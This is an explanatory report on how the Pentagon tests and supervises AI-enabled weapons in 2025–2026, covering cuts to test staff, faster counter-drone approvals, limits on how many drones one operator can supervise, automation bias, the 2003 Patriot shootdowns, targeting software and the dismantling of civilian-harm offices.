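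The Pentagon later reversed a small part of it. GAO's June 2026 audit, *Weapon Systems Testing*, lists the authorised civilian posts by area.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
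| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May rows add up to 89 rather than 126. The other 37 posts probably belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that one of them handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The office may therefore have lost some of the people best able to work out how to test AI.

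Ten of the 15 restored posts went to space and cyber. The air, naval and land teams, which would presumably handle uncrewed jets, drone ships and Army drones, had 48 posts in total before the cut and 19 in January 2026. The remaining staff told the GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as one gap, which matters because jamming is the most likely reason for a drone to lose contact with its operator.

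Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. He removed the senior civilian deputies, whose rank was roughly equal to that of a two-star general. The office mostly has to rely on persuasion, and a general in charge of a weapon can more easily ignore an official well below his own rank.

### What the office no longer examines

The office had 265 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. In the three years before that, the list had ranged from 237 to 266. Some programmes came off because they had finished testing, merged or ended, but others came off because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. Even with the shorter list, there are now nearly four programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from about two.

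Fast-track programmes are the larger gap in oversight. The Pentagon's "middle tier" route lets a programme skip many of the usual steps to produce a prototype or field a weapon quickly. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to examine more of these programmes, but by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110. Its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. The law does not explicitly give the office oversight of middle-tier programmes, and the GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should.

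The GAO identified a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults. It did not identify a weapon that already had. If the services' own testers are thorough, they may catch most problems without DOT&E. But Warren's letter, which Representative Donald Norcross also signed, refers to the services cutting their testing capabilities too.

Congress has tried to limit the damage from the cuts. A law passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. Spending legislation then gave Hegseth two months to submit a report on the cuts, including a "detailed program plan" for independent testing, according to Bloomberg (2026). By May 2026 he had not delivered the report.

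Outsiders also have less information now. On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, put 25 years of its unclassified annual reports behind a login that requires a military identity card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon's reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into a profile of American weaknesses. That is plausible for reports on flaws in weapons still in use, but it hardly explains restricting reports on weapons that retired years ago. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office is legally required to publish them online.

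### The January 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth applied the same priority to AI across the department in a strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed certification, test and evaluation, and slow contracting and hiring among the "blockers" to eliminate.

His main tool is the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the direction of the under secretary for research and engineering. It may waive any requirement not set by statute and refer other obstacles to higher officials. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called the board a "barrier removal SWAT team" and said the department now treated barriers such as testing as operational risks.

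Whether the board could waive a check depends on whether the check comes from law or Pentagon policy. The law requires DOT&E's report on a major weapon, so the board cannot waive it. Much of the rest is Pentagon policy, including Directive 3000.09, many safety-board procedures and the requirement for lawyers to review weapons in advance. If the board waived a legal review, the law of war would still bind the United States, but nobody would have checked whether the weapon complied with it. The directive has its own procedure for waiving senior review, and that procedure probably takes precedence, though the memo contains no exception for weapons. No list of the board's waivers had become public by early December 2026.

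The under secretary who runs the board is also one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. The under secretary is therefore responsible for both removing delays and refusing designs that are not ready.

In the memo, Hegseth also says he wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Most will probably help with planning and paperwork, but one project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work up to and including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A month is very little time to repeat tests of anything used in those steps. But the memo also calls for better simulation and for feedback from operators within days, both of which can reveal faults that a single large test at the end would miss.

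The Pentagon can speed up testing without doing less of it. A tester who sees the software every month can find a problem while it is still cheap to fix, and is much less likely to delay the weapon at the end. In December 2025 the GAO found that Pentagon policies for major and middle-tier programmes largely failed to follow leading practices such as involving testers early. Warren and Norcross wrote in August that the department had not addressed any of that report's 13 recommendations.

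The memo also changed what "responsible AI" means at the Pentagon. In a 2024 statement, the Department of Defense described work such as publishing ethical principles for AI and maintaining a toolkit that helped projects find and track departures from them. The Chief Digital and AI Office is responsible for that work. In the January memo's section "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Hegseth instead addressed ideological "tuning" of models and limits that suppliers place on military use. He did not mention reliability or testing there, and he told the office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

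A month later, the GAO found that only three of the ten responsible-AI posts were filled. The vacancies may well predate the memo, and it is unclear where the missing staff went. The office now also has to rank AI projects by speed and impact.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI removed several layers of pre-deployment review. But it also ordered standard methods for testing high-security AI systems within 120 days (by 3 October), as Small Wars Journal notes. Good standard methods would help the remaining testers more than almost anything else on this list, because programmes would no longer each have to invent their own.

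### Faster review in the counter-drone memo

Counter-drone weapons, such as the jammers, lasers and guns that defend bases, are the clearest case so far of how the Pentagon speeds up review. A supervised automatic gun that defends a base is usually exempt from senior review, so testing, safety review and legal review may be the only checks on it.

Hegseth signed the memo on 28 September 2026. Imagine that the Army has already approved a jammer for one of its bases and an Air Force commander now wants the same model. Under the terms that ExecutiveGov describes, the second approval would go roughly as follows:

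1. The Air Force accepts the Army's safety review. It may not repeat the review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
2. Lawyers finish any review they still need to do within ten days of receiving the necessary information.
3. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials issue an interim or time-limited approval while others complete the paperwork.
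4. An official who refuses the request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force.
5. If nobody answers within 30 days, the commander notifies Hegseth's office.

*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the task force also keeps a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures. If an Air Force engineer can see exactly what the Army tested, reviews should be better as well as faster. The memo usefully says that buying or delivering a system is not a success until operators can use it lawfully and safely. According to the St Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the Pentagon release, the memo does not authorise any compromise of public safety.

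Ten days is enough to review a familiar jammer with a complete file, but it would be tight for a gun that picks its own targets. A lawyer who found the error rates inadequate would need new tests, which could not be done in that time. The effect of the limit will depend largely on who decides whether the information is complete and the ten days have begun. Interim approval has a similar weakness, since the published accounts give no number of trials that would show "low or manageable risk". Twenty trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

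On 5 November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, which tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The first version had a deputy general counsel for the Pentagon's portfolio managers coordinate legal help. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the new version removes that lawyer and sends completed reviews to the general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. It also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review". The Pentagon did not immediately explain the changes, which may only correct a mistake about who holds which job. Still, the lawyer who now passes on the reviews works for the task force that is trying to field the weapons.

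### Lives lost to delay and evidence from another place

Hegseth made the Pentagon's general case for speed in a November 2025 speech, quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That case is strong when the weapon is defensive. A base waiting for approval of its jammer cannot use it to stop a drone, and its troops bear the danger. The military counted 230 drone incursions over its American installations in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in roughly the same period a year later, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Most of those drones did no reported harm, but Ukraine and Russia have shown how much damage small armed drones can do.

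The three services also gain little by each drop-testing the same warhead from the same height. Skipping the repeat tests would lose almost nothing, and reviewers could spend the time saved on designs that nobody has examined.

Problems arise when the second base differs from the first. A jammer tested in an empty desert may be safe for the soldiers beside it but still disrupt aircraft landings when used near a city airport. Because the model and its settings are the same, an official in a hurry could reasonably conclude that nothing material has changed. The memo requires a new review when a change creates a new risk, but someone has to notice the risk first, and an official who asks for more tests must expect to justify the delay.

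An incident in El Paso, Texas, seven months before the memo, shows how the setting in which a weapon is used can matter. *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says border officers at Fort Bliss fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon at metallic party balloons, which they mistook for drug cartels' drones. Nobody had coordinated the firing with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which soon afterwards closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. The laser apparently worked as designed, so successful firings on a remote range would not have revealed the problems with identifying the target and warning the FAA.

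The government has since added a check for such mistakes. In an agreement announced on 9 November, five departments gave the FAA a role in assessing the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and reviewing their safeguards, according to Airforce Technology's *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*. The FAA can recommend changes and restrict the airspace if it finds a danger. Hegseth cites the southern border as proof that lasers can now operate safely alongside civilian aircraft. However, the FAA's responsibilities are mostly domestic, so at an overseas base the commander and the task force would have to judge for themselves whether tests done in Texas still apply.

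## How many machines one person can supervise

Even a well-tested drone needs a supervisor with enough time to monitor it, and each machine gets less of that time as the fleet grows. Swarms only make sense if one person can supervise many machines, but in 2019 military uncrewed aircraft still usually had at least one operator each, according to *GURU* (2026), which cites DARPA.

### The fan-out estimate

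Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of similar robots that one person can run at once the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains how it works. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Then:

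fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a patrol drone can fly for 120 seconds on its last instructions, and the operator needs 20 seconds to check it and give it new ones. The fan-out is 120/20 + 1, or 7, because the operator has time to attend to six other drones while the first flies unattended.

Measured fan-out has often been low. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan its own steps and 1.66 for one that could not. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found that the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight, though they suspected this depended heavily on the task.

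Group commands can let one person supervise many more machines. If one 20-second order goes to ten drones, each takes up only two seconds of the operator's time, and the fan-out rises to 61. This works well for sending drones to search a valley but not for deciding what to attack, because if ten drones find ten different vehicles, the operator has to make ten separate judgments.

Suppose a swarm finds many possible targets at once and, over ten minutes, sends its operator 60 requests to fire. That leaves ten seconds for each. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the operator can answer only 30. The rest must wait while the targets move and the drones' batteries run down. A drone circling over a target while it waits for permission has almost no neglect time, so the formula gives a fan-out close to one.

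The formula also assumes that requests arrive evenly and that the operator can switch from one drone to another without having to remember what the last one was doing. It leaves out fatigue, mistakes and the operator's other work. The Air Force's early plan for two uncrewed jets per fighter is well below a fan-out of seven, but the person supervising them may also be flying a fighter in combat. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets no maximum number of machines per operator.

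### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested much bigger groups of robots. In November 2021 one of its teams sent small drones and ground robots into a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base, to gather clues and find a "high-value target". *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that the team used up to 139 real aircraft and 44 real ground robots. On the main data-collection days it had 81 to 93 real machines, and simulated ones took the total past 100.

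The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander issued "tactics", such as searching the outside of a building, instead of steering each robot. Software could then choose suitable robots, which planned their own routes. One such order was meant to send out nearly 60 vehicles.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these data to calculate a workload score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload, which occurred in 377 of 12,181 usable readings, or about 3 per cent.

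Some periods were much harder than average. On 16 November, while visitors watched, the commander spent 35 minutes trying to keep as many of 91 real vehicles moving as possible. Robots blocked one another, and the commander stepped in early with new orders instead of letting the software resolve the blockages. During that period, 16 per cent of the readings showed overload. Later that morning, the commander was overloaded for three minutes and 35 seconds while trying to work out which vehicles were still active. At the rate in the earlier example, 21 requests to fire would have arrived in that time.

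Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm, and they have a good case, at least for moving it around a town. The result is better than earlier work suggested. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that workload had risen, and performance had often fallen, as researchers added ground robots.

The trials are much weaker evidence that one person can supervise 100 armed robots. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that passed orders to the robots. The researchers estimated visual workload from a model because their eye tracker did not fit under the headset.

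More importantly, nobody had to identify a real target. Printed tags, similar to barcodes, stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the robots looked up what each tag represented. In combat, an operator might have to decide whether a man is holding a rifle or a shovel. The design also assumed a fast, reliable data link, but radio network failures disrupted the first 90 minutes of one shift, even without any enemy interference.

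### When people trust the software too much

An operator with ten seconds per decision will be tempted to accept whatever the software suggests. Psychologists call this excessive reliance automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive.

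After five practice rounds, each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from partly hidden pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then suggested an answer that was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could change their own.

People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. When AI gave the advice, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Switching was not always a mistake, because the AI was sometimes right, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could make some operators too trusting.

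Participants who did badly in the practice rounds were also more likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got none of the five right did so more than a quarter of the time, compared with 18 per cent of the time for those who got all five right. Operators who are struggling to make out a blurred image may therefore rely on the software most.

A follow-up experiment had more encouraging results for soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets took the same test in May 2025. In the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public.

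Those percentages understate how often participants followed wrong advice, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. At the cadets' rate, an operator in a real attack would accept about one in 12 of the software's wrong recommendations.

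The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about the same rate as the public. This probably overstates their distrust, because the 516 trials in the calculation seem to include cases where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. That count is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice.

Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, but in only 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. This is a sensible response, but it makes honest reporting of test results very important. An operator told that a drone has "passed testing" may trust it for a bad reason if its 80 trials were flown with an older version of the software.

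Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they fail to act when a system raises no alarm. The second error is the greater risk for someone supervising an autonomous weapon. The researchers also cite a review that found people make more such mistakes with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. An operator whose drone is almost always right gets little practice at catching its errors.

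### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failure of supervised autonomy involves Patriot, the Army's air-defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, reported that one aircraft had been classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

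The supposed anti-radiation missile was a Tornado jet. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that it was returning from a mission on 23 March and that the Patriot crew had 60 seconds to identify it. Patriot displays its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The soldiers were therefore mostly judging a label the software had already applied.

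Britain's defence ministry found several causes, FlightGlobal (2004) reports. A power fault had probably disabled the equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly, although the equipment seemed normal to the aircrew. The ministry also blamed Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the Patriot crew's training. The battery was in "autonomous mode", which here meant it was working separately from the wider air-defence network, not firing without its crew.

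The Defense Science Board also blamed poor identification equipment, a weakness it said many exercises had already revealed. It criticised the weak links between air-defence systems, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". It also found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

Those procedures made sense for a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot units fired at nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had recognised every missile but mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong 82 per cent of the time. The software's actual error rate was evidently much lower, but with so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare error was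 likely to kill someone.

The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", because it had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, along with better displays, software and training.

More human control does not always prevent mistakes. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Operators need a way to tell when the software is wrong, and an instruction to trust it more or to trust it less does not give them one.

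### When the link is cut

The Patriot crews were connected to their launchers, but an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator. The operator can then no longer approve or stop an attack, so any human control has to come before the link is lost. With terminal guidance, the operator has already picked the target vehicle by then. For a drone that searches for its own targets, the commander can only approve the conditions before launch, mainly where and how long it may search and what type of target it may attack.

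Machines can already do some tasks without a communications link. *GURU* describes DARPA's CODE programme, in which one mission commander supervised several aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. However, continuing a mission is easier than choosing a lawful target.

Limits on a drone's search time, search area and target type can reduce mistaken attacks, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose ten civilian lorries an hour cross the search area, and the software mistakes one in 100 for an armoured vehicle. In a six-minute search, the drone will see one lorry on average, so the commander should expect about one attack on a lorry in 100 missions. If each search lasts an hour, the number rises to nearly ten. Halving the area would roughly halve the number of lorries the drone sees, and restricting the drone to a target type that looks less like a lorry would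 lower the error rate.

This works only if the commander knows how much traffic there will be. If fighting closes another road after launch and 200 lorries arrive instead of ten, the risk rises twentyfold and nobody can send the drone new instructions. The directive requires the drone to break off outside the approved time and area, but that would not help because the lorries would be within both. The directive has also dropped its 2012 rule on lost communications.

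### Approval, a veto or limits set in advance

A commander can control a swarm's attacks by approving each one, by keeping a veto over them or by setting limits before launch. The differences between these methods matter most when the operator has too little time or loses the link.

| | Approval of each strike | Veto | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, because each attack waits for a person | Fast, because attacks go ahead unless a person objects | Fastest, because nobody has to respond |
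| Too many targets at once | Unanswered requests become missed attacks | Attacks that nobody has checked go ahead | No effect on the drones |
| Jamming | No new attacks | The veto no longer works, so the weapon must stop or attack unsupervised | The limits still apply, but nobody can update them |
| Most likely error | A missed target or a hurried approval | A wrong attack that nobody noticed in time | The same mistake by many drones, or an attack based on old information |

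In the earlier example of 60 requests, where each proper check takes 20 seconds, the operator has time to check only 30. If the swarm needs approval, the other 30 attacks do not happen, but if the operator has only a veto, they go ahead unchecked. Running out of time therefore protects people on the ground when approval is required and endangers them when the operator has only a veto, even though the operator works equally hard in both cases.

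That is a strong reason to require approval where civilians are nearby. A veto is better suited to a ship under massed missile attack, especially if the airspace around it is otherwise empty, because incoming missiles are then easier to tell from civilian traffic. The 2003 shootings show how much empty airspace matters.

A swarm could also combine all three controls. It could have strict limits on time and area, need approval for each attack while its link works, and return home if the link fails. Jamming would then stop some attacks, and an enemy would quickly learn that it is a cheap defence. This vulnerability is the main military argument for letting drones continue on their own, and the argument gets stronger as jammers spread.

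### Whether supervision at scale is real

Critics argue that supervising a large fleet gives people responsibility without much control. The title of *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems that covers both Patriot and the Iranian airliner, expresses this view. Software selects what appears on the operator's screen, and the operator has seconds to respond, often with no evidence except what the same software supplies. If the operator approves a wrong target, an inquiry can blame them even though they had no realistic chance of catching the error.

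The Patriot case fits this description well. So does the swarm operator with ten seconds per request.

One argument is that people can exercise control by choosing good limits. Suppose a naval commander sends drones into a stretch of sea for 20 minutes to attack one class of warship, after checking that no civilian vessels are near. The commander may have had an hour to study the area and take legal advice, which arguably involves more human judgment than giving 60 approvals in ten minutes.

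This is convincing for open sea, where a commander can often see most of what is there and warships look different from fishing boats. It is much less convincing for a town, where people and vehicles come and go within minutes and soldiers may use ordinary cars. Limits can also exist in name only. Permission to attack "military vehicles" across a province for two days sets an area, a time and a target type, but leaves nearly every important choice to the software.

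The military could also match the size of an attack to the number of operators. If one person can properly check 30 targets in ten minutes, a unit with two operators could launch its drones in waves that are unlikely to produce more than 60 requests in that time. This would give up some of the personnel savings that make swarms attractive.

To find how many drones one person can supervise, testers would need to have operators identify difficult targets amid civilians and jamming, then count wrong approvals as the swarm grows from five drones to 20 or 50. The OFFSET commanders handled a swarm without having to identify difficult targets, and the West Point cadets identified such targets only one at a time.

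## Targeting rules and the offices that protect civilians

In most planned attacks, analysts and planners, often at a distant headquarters, identify the target and put it on a list before someone else fires the weapon. The same rules govern that work whether a Tomahawk missile is launched from a destroyer or from a container on a drone ship. If the list is wrong, an operator who approves every launch may still approve an attack on civilians.

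### The joint targeting cycle

American commands choose what to attack through a six-step procedure called the joint targeting cycle. Software can now help with most of the steps.

| Step | What people do | What AI software can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set objectives | The commander decides what the attacks should achieve and sets limits. | Little directly |
| 2. Develop targets | Analysts find possible targets, work out what each is used for and rank them. | Spot objects in images, combine reports and rank candidates |
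| 3. Choose weapons | Planners match a weapon to each target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. | Compare the weapons within range and suggest a match |
| 4. Decide | The commander approves targets and assigns forces. | Set out the options |
| 5. Attack | Units plan the mission, check that the target is still valid and strike. | Update the target's position |
| 6. Assess | Analysts judge the damage and advise whether to strike again. | Compare images from before and after |

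The law of war always requires commanders to attack only military targets, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Rules of engagement add limits for a particular operation. Staff keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools, and military lawyers advise the commander before the commander decides.

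An error in the second step is especially dangerous because it carries into the later steps. If analysts record a school as a barracks, planners will pick a weapon suited to a barracks, their estimate of civilian deaths will assume that soldiers are inside, and a lawyer will review the strike as an attack on a barracks. The target may pass through all these reviews without anyone checking what the building is.

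Commands also lack a common standard for how sure they must be of a target's identity. In a May evaluation, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that the Joint Staff had not specified how confident an officer must be before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that nobody had asked it to. Without a standard, one command could attack based on the same blurred image that led another to wait.

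The main software in the cycle is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines more than 150 data sources and is used between the first intelligence reports and the later reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Staff used to spend hours drawing up lists of proposed targets. Before the February 2026 attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes, officials told Bloomberg. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg made Maven a formal acquisition programme, CSIS reports.

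### Why the directive can miss targeting software

Directive 3000.09 was written for weapons, and Maven doesn't fire any. A missile sent to a target that a person approved in Maven counts as semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review.

Even CSIS's proposed wider definition would exclude Maven as the Pentagon describes its use, because a person makes the final decision. A rule covering such software would have to address how often its recommendations are wrong, how old the information behind them may be, and how much time a person must have to check them.

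### The April 2026 doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its manual of official targeting procedures. The manual is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published the new version, and the only public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the revised text and described it in the June article that NDTV republished, so outsiders know it only through Bloomberg's quotations.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. It envisions a shift to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would replace human approval with a veto, which offers little protection when an operator is short of time or an enemy jams the link. The chapter also anticipates that the military may need "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon had already fallen out with its AI supplier Anthropic over that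 prospect.

The manual also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use, and it cautions in an appendix that automation does not replace human thinking. According to NDTV, it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement is about current technology, so it does not contradict the chapter, which is about the future. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the changes significant and said they came from a multiyear review. It is unclear whether the war in Iran influenced them.

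Joint doctrine is official advice, as the DoD Inspector General noted when criticising an earlier change to it, so the new chapter doesn't authorise any weapon and the directive still applies. But planners train with the manual, which now describes machines starting attacks while people watch. On the day Bloomberg's article appeared, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

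### The civilian-harm plan and what it achieved

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians whom the military had misidentified. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, ordered a plan to reduce such deaths, and the Pentagon released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan a year after the strike. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025.

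One result was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff, does research and collects lessons from past strikes. Its founding head, Michael McNerney, had co-written a RAND study of the 2017 battle for Raqqa in Syria. Military Times' *Pentagon taps official to oversee civilian protection in war zones* (2023) reports that the study found no violation of the law of war, but concluded that the decision to encircle the city had contributed to civilian harm. This is a reason to involve specialists early, because a lawyer reviewing one strike cannot change the plan for the whole battle.

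The plan also put advisers inside the commands. According to Fadel and Bowman's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026), the advisers watch who goes in and out of a building to tell a headquarters from a school, count the civilians nearby and suggest smaller bombs. Some acted as a "red team" assigned to argue against a proposed strike. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (ProPublica, in Defense One, 2026) puts the cost of the whole effort at about $80 million a year, roughly the price of two of the Navy's medium drone ships.

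The DoD Inspector General found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives (the evaluation gives both figures) and partly completed the rest. It had issued a department-wide policy and added civilian protection to its manuals on planning and targeting. The Center had trained 212 people from the commands and other agencies, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

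Much of this had yet to reach operations. Only five of ten commands had drafted their own procedures, and only three showed they had even partly worked the civilian surroundings into their war plans. Few had practised using the teams meant to assess reports of civilian deaths. The planned database of such reports was officially on schedule, but users who tested it found it unusable. Fourteen or fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024.

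Nobody knows how many lives the programme saved. In 2024 the GAO recommended that the Pentagon set performance goals to show whether the plan was working, and the Pentagon refused. The best available evidence comes from commanders who had a chance to get rid of the programme. In early 2025 Central Command wrote in a memo that the programme's staff had made its strikes more accurate and that losing them would increase the risk of hitting the wrong target. There is some reason for caution because commanders like to keep their staff, but Central Command was writing to a new defense secretary who had made it fairly clear that he wanted a different answer.

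The Center for Civilians in Conflict writes in Just Security that many of the evaluation's findings match its own research. But it also notes that the Pentagon's previous inspector general was suddenly dismissed and that his successor's earlier ties to the Trump administration have raised doubts about the office's independence. The Center's former chief of harm assessments called the evaluation a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Policy officials also would not let the evaluators watch a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress.

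### The 2025 cuts

Soon after taking office, Hegseth asked the commands to choose between cutting the programme's staff by 65 per cent, keeping only one small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme. Defense One reports that nine chose the 65 per cent cut, the smallest cut offered, and two rejected all three options. The Army's civilian leadership wanted to end the programme altogether.

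Pentagon leaders had decided by March 2025 to close the civilian-protection offices, according to officials quoted in *Pentagon moves to gut operations focused on reducing civilian harm* (Horton, Kelly and Lamothe, 2025). But the DoD Inspector General notes that more than a year later Hegseth had still not announced a formal decision. The programme shrank anyway, as the Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors, the steering committee stopped meeting, and staff left or moved to other jobs.

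| Staff | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | A little under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time | Defense One |
| Whole programme | More than 150 | About two dozen | Fadel and Bowman |
| The Center | 40 | 9 | The Intercept |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 | Defense One |
| Central Command | 10 | 1 | Los Angeles Times |

The starting figures vary, perhaps because some counts include unfilled or part-time posts, but in every account very few people remained. Central Command had said it needed at least nine people to function.

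The cuts overlapped with a US bombing campaign in Yemen in the spring of 2025. The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed. The monitoring group Airwars counted at least 224, nearly as many as in the previous 23 years of American attacks there. The cuts may have contributed to the deaths, but the campaign was also far more intense than earlier attacks, so the totals alone cannot show whether the cuts played a part. The Center might have helped explain the deaths, but an official told The Intercept that it was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the strikes.

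### The duties that remain

Congress has not repealed the two laws behind these offices. One requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The policy must include common standards for investigating casualties and a way for the public to report them. The other law requires the defense secretary to operate the Center, and in May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal it.

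Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, says the Pentagon complies with both laws because it has appointed the official and the Center still has full-time staff. The DoD Inspector General disagrees because the laws also assign work that must be done. The unfinished database, for example, was meant to support three of the Center's nine legal purposes. Colby declined to write a compliance plan, and the Inspector General's recommendation remained unresolved. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a House hearing that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

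The duty to receive reports was tested after the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026. Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command and learned that the command had no way to handle it. The Pentagon referred Airwars to the Center, which by then had nine people.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials gave totals of 168 to 180, which the United States has not confirmed. Within days, military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into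 deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that Central Command then appointed a general from outside the command to investigate.

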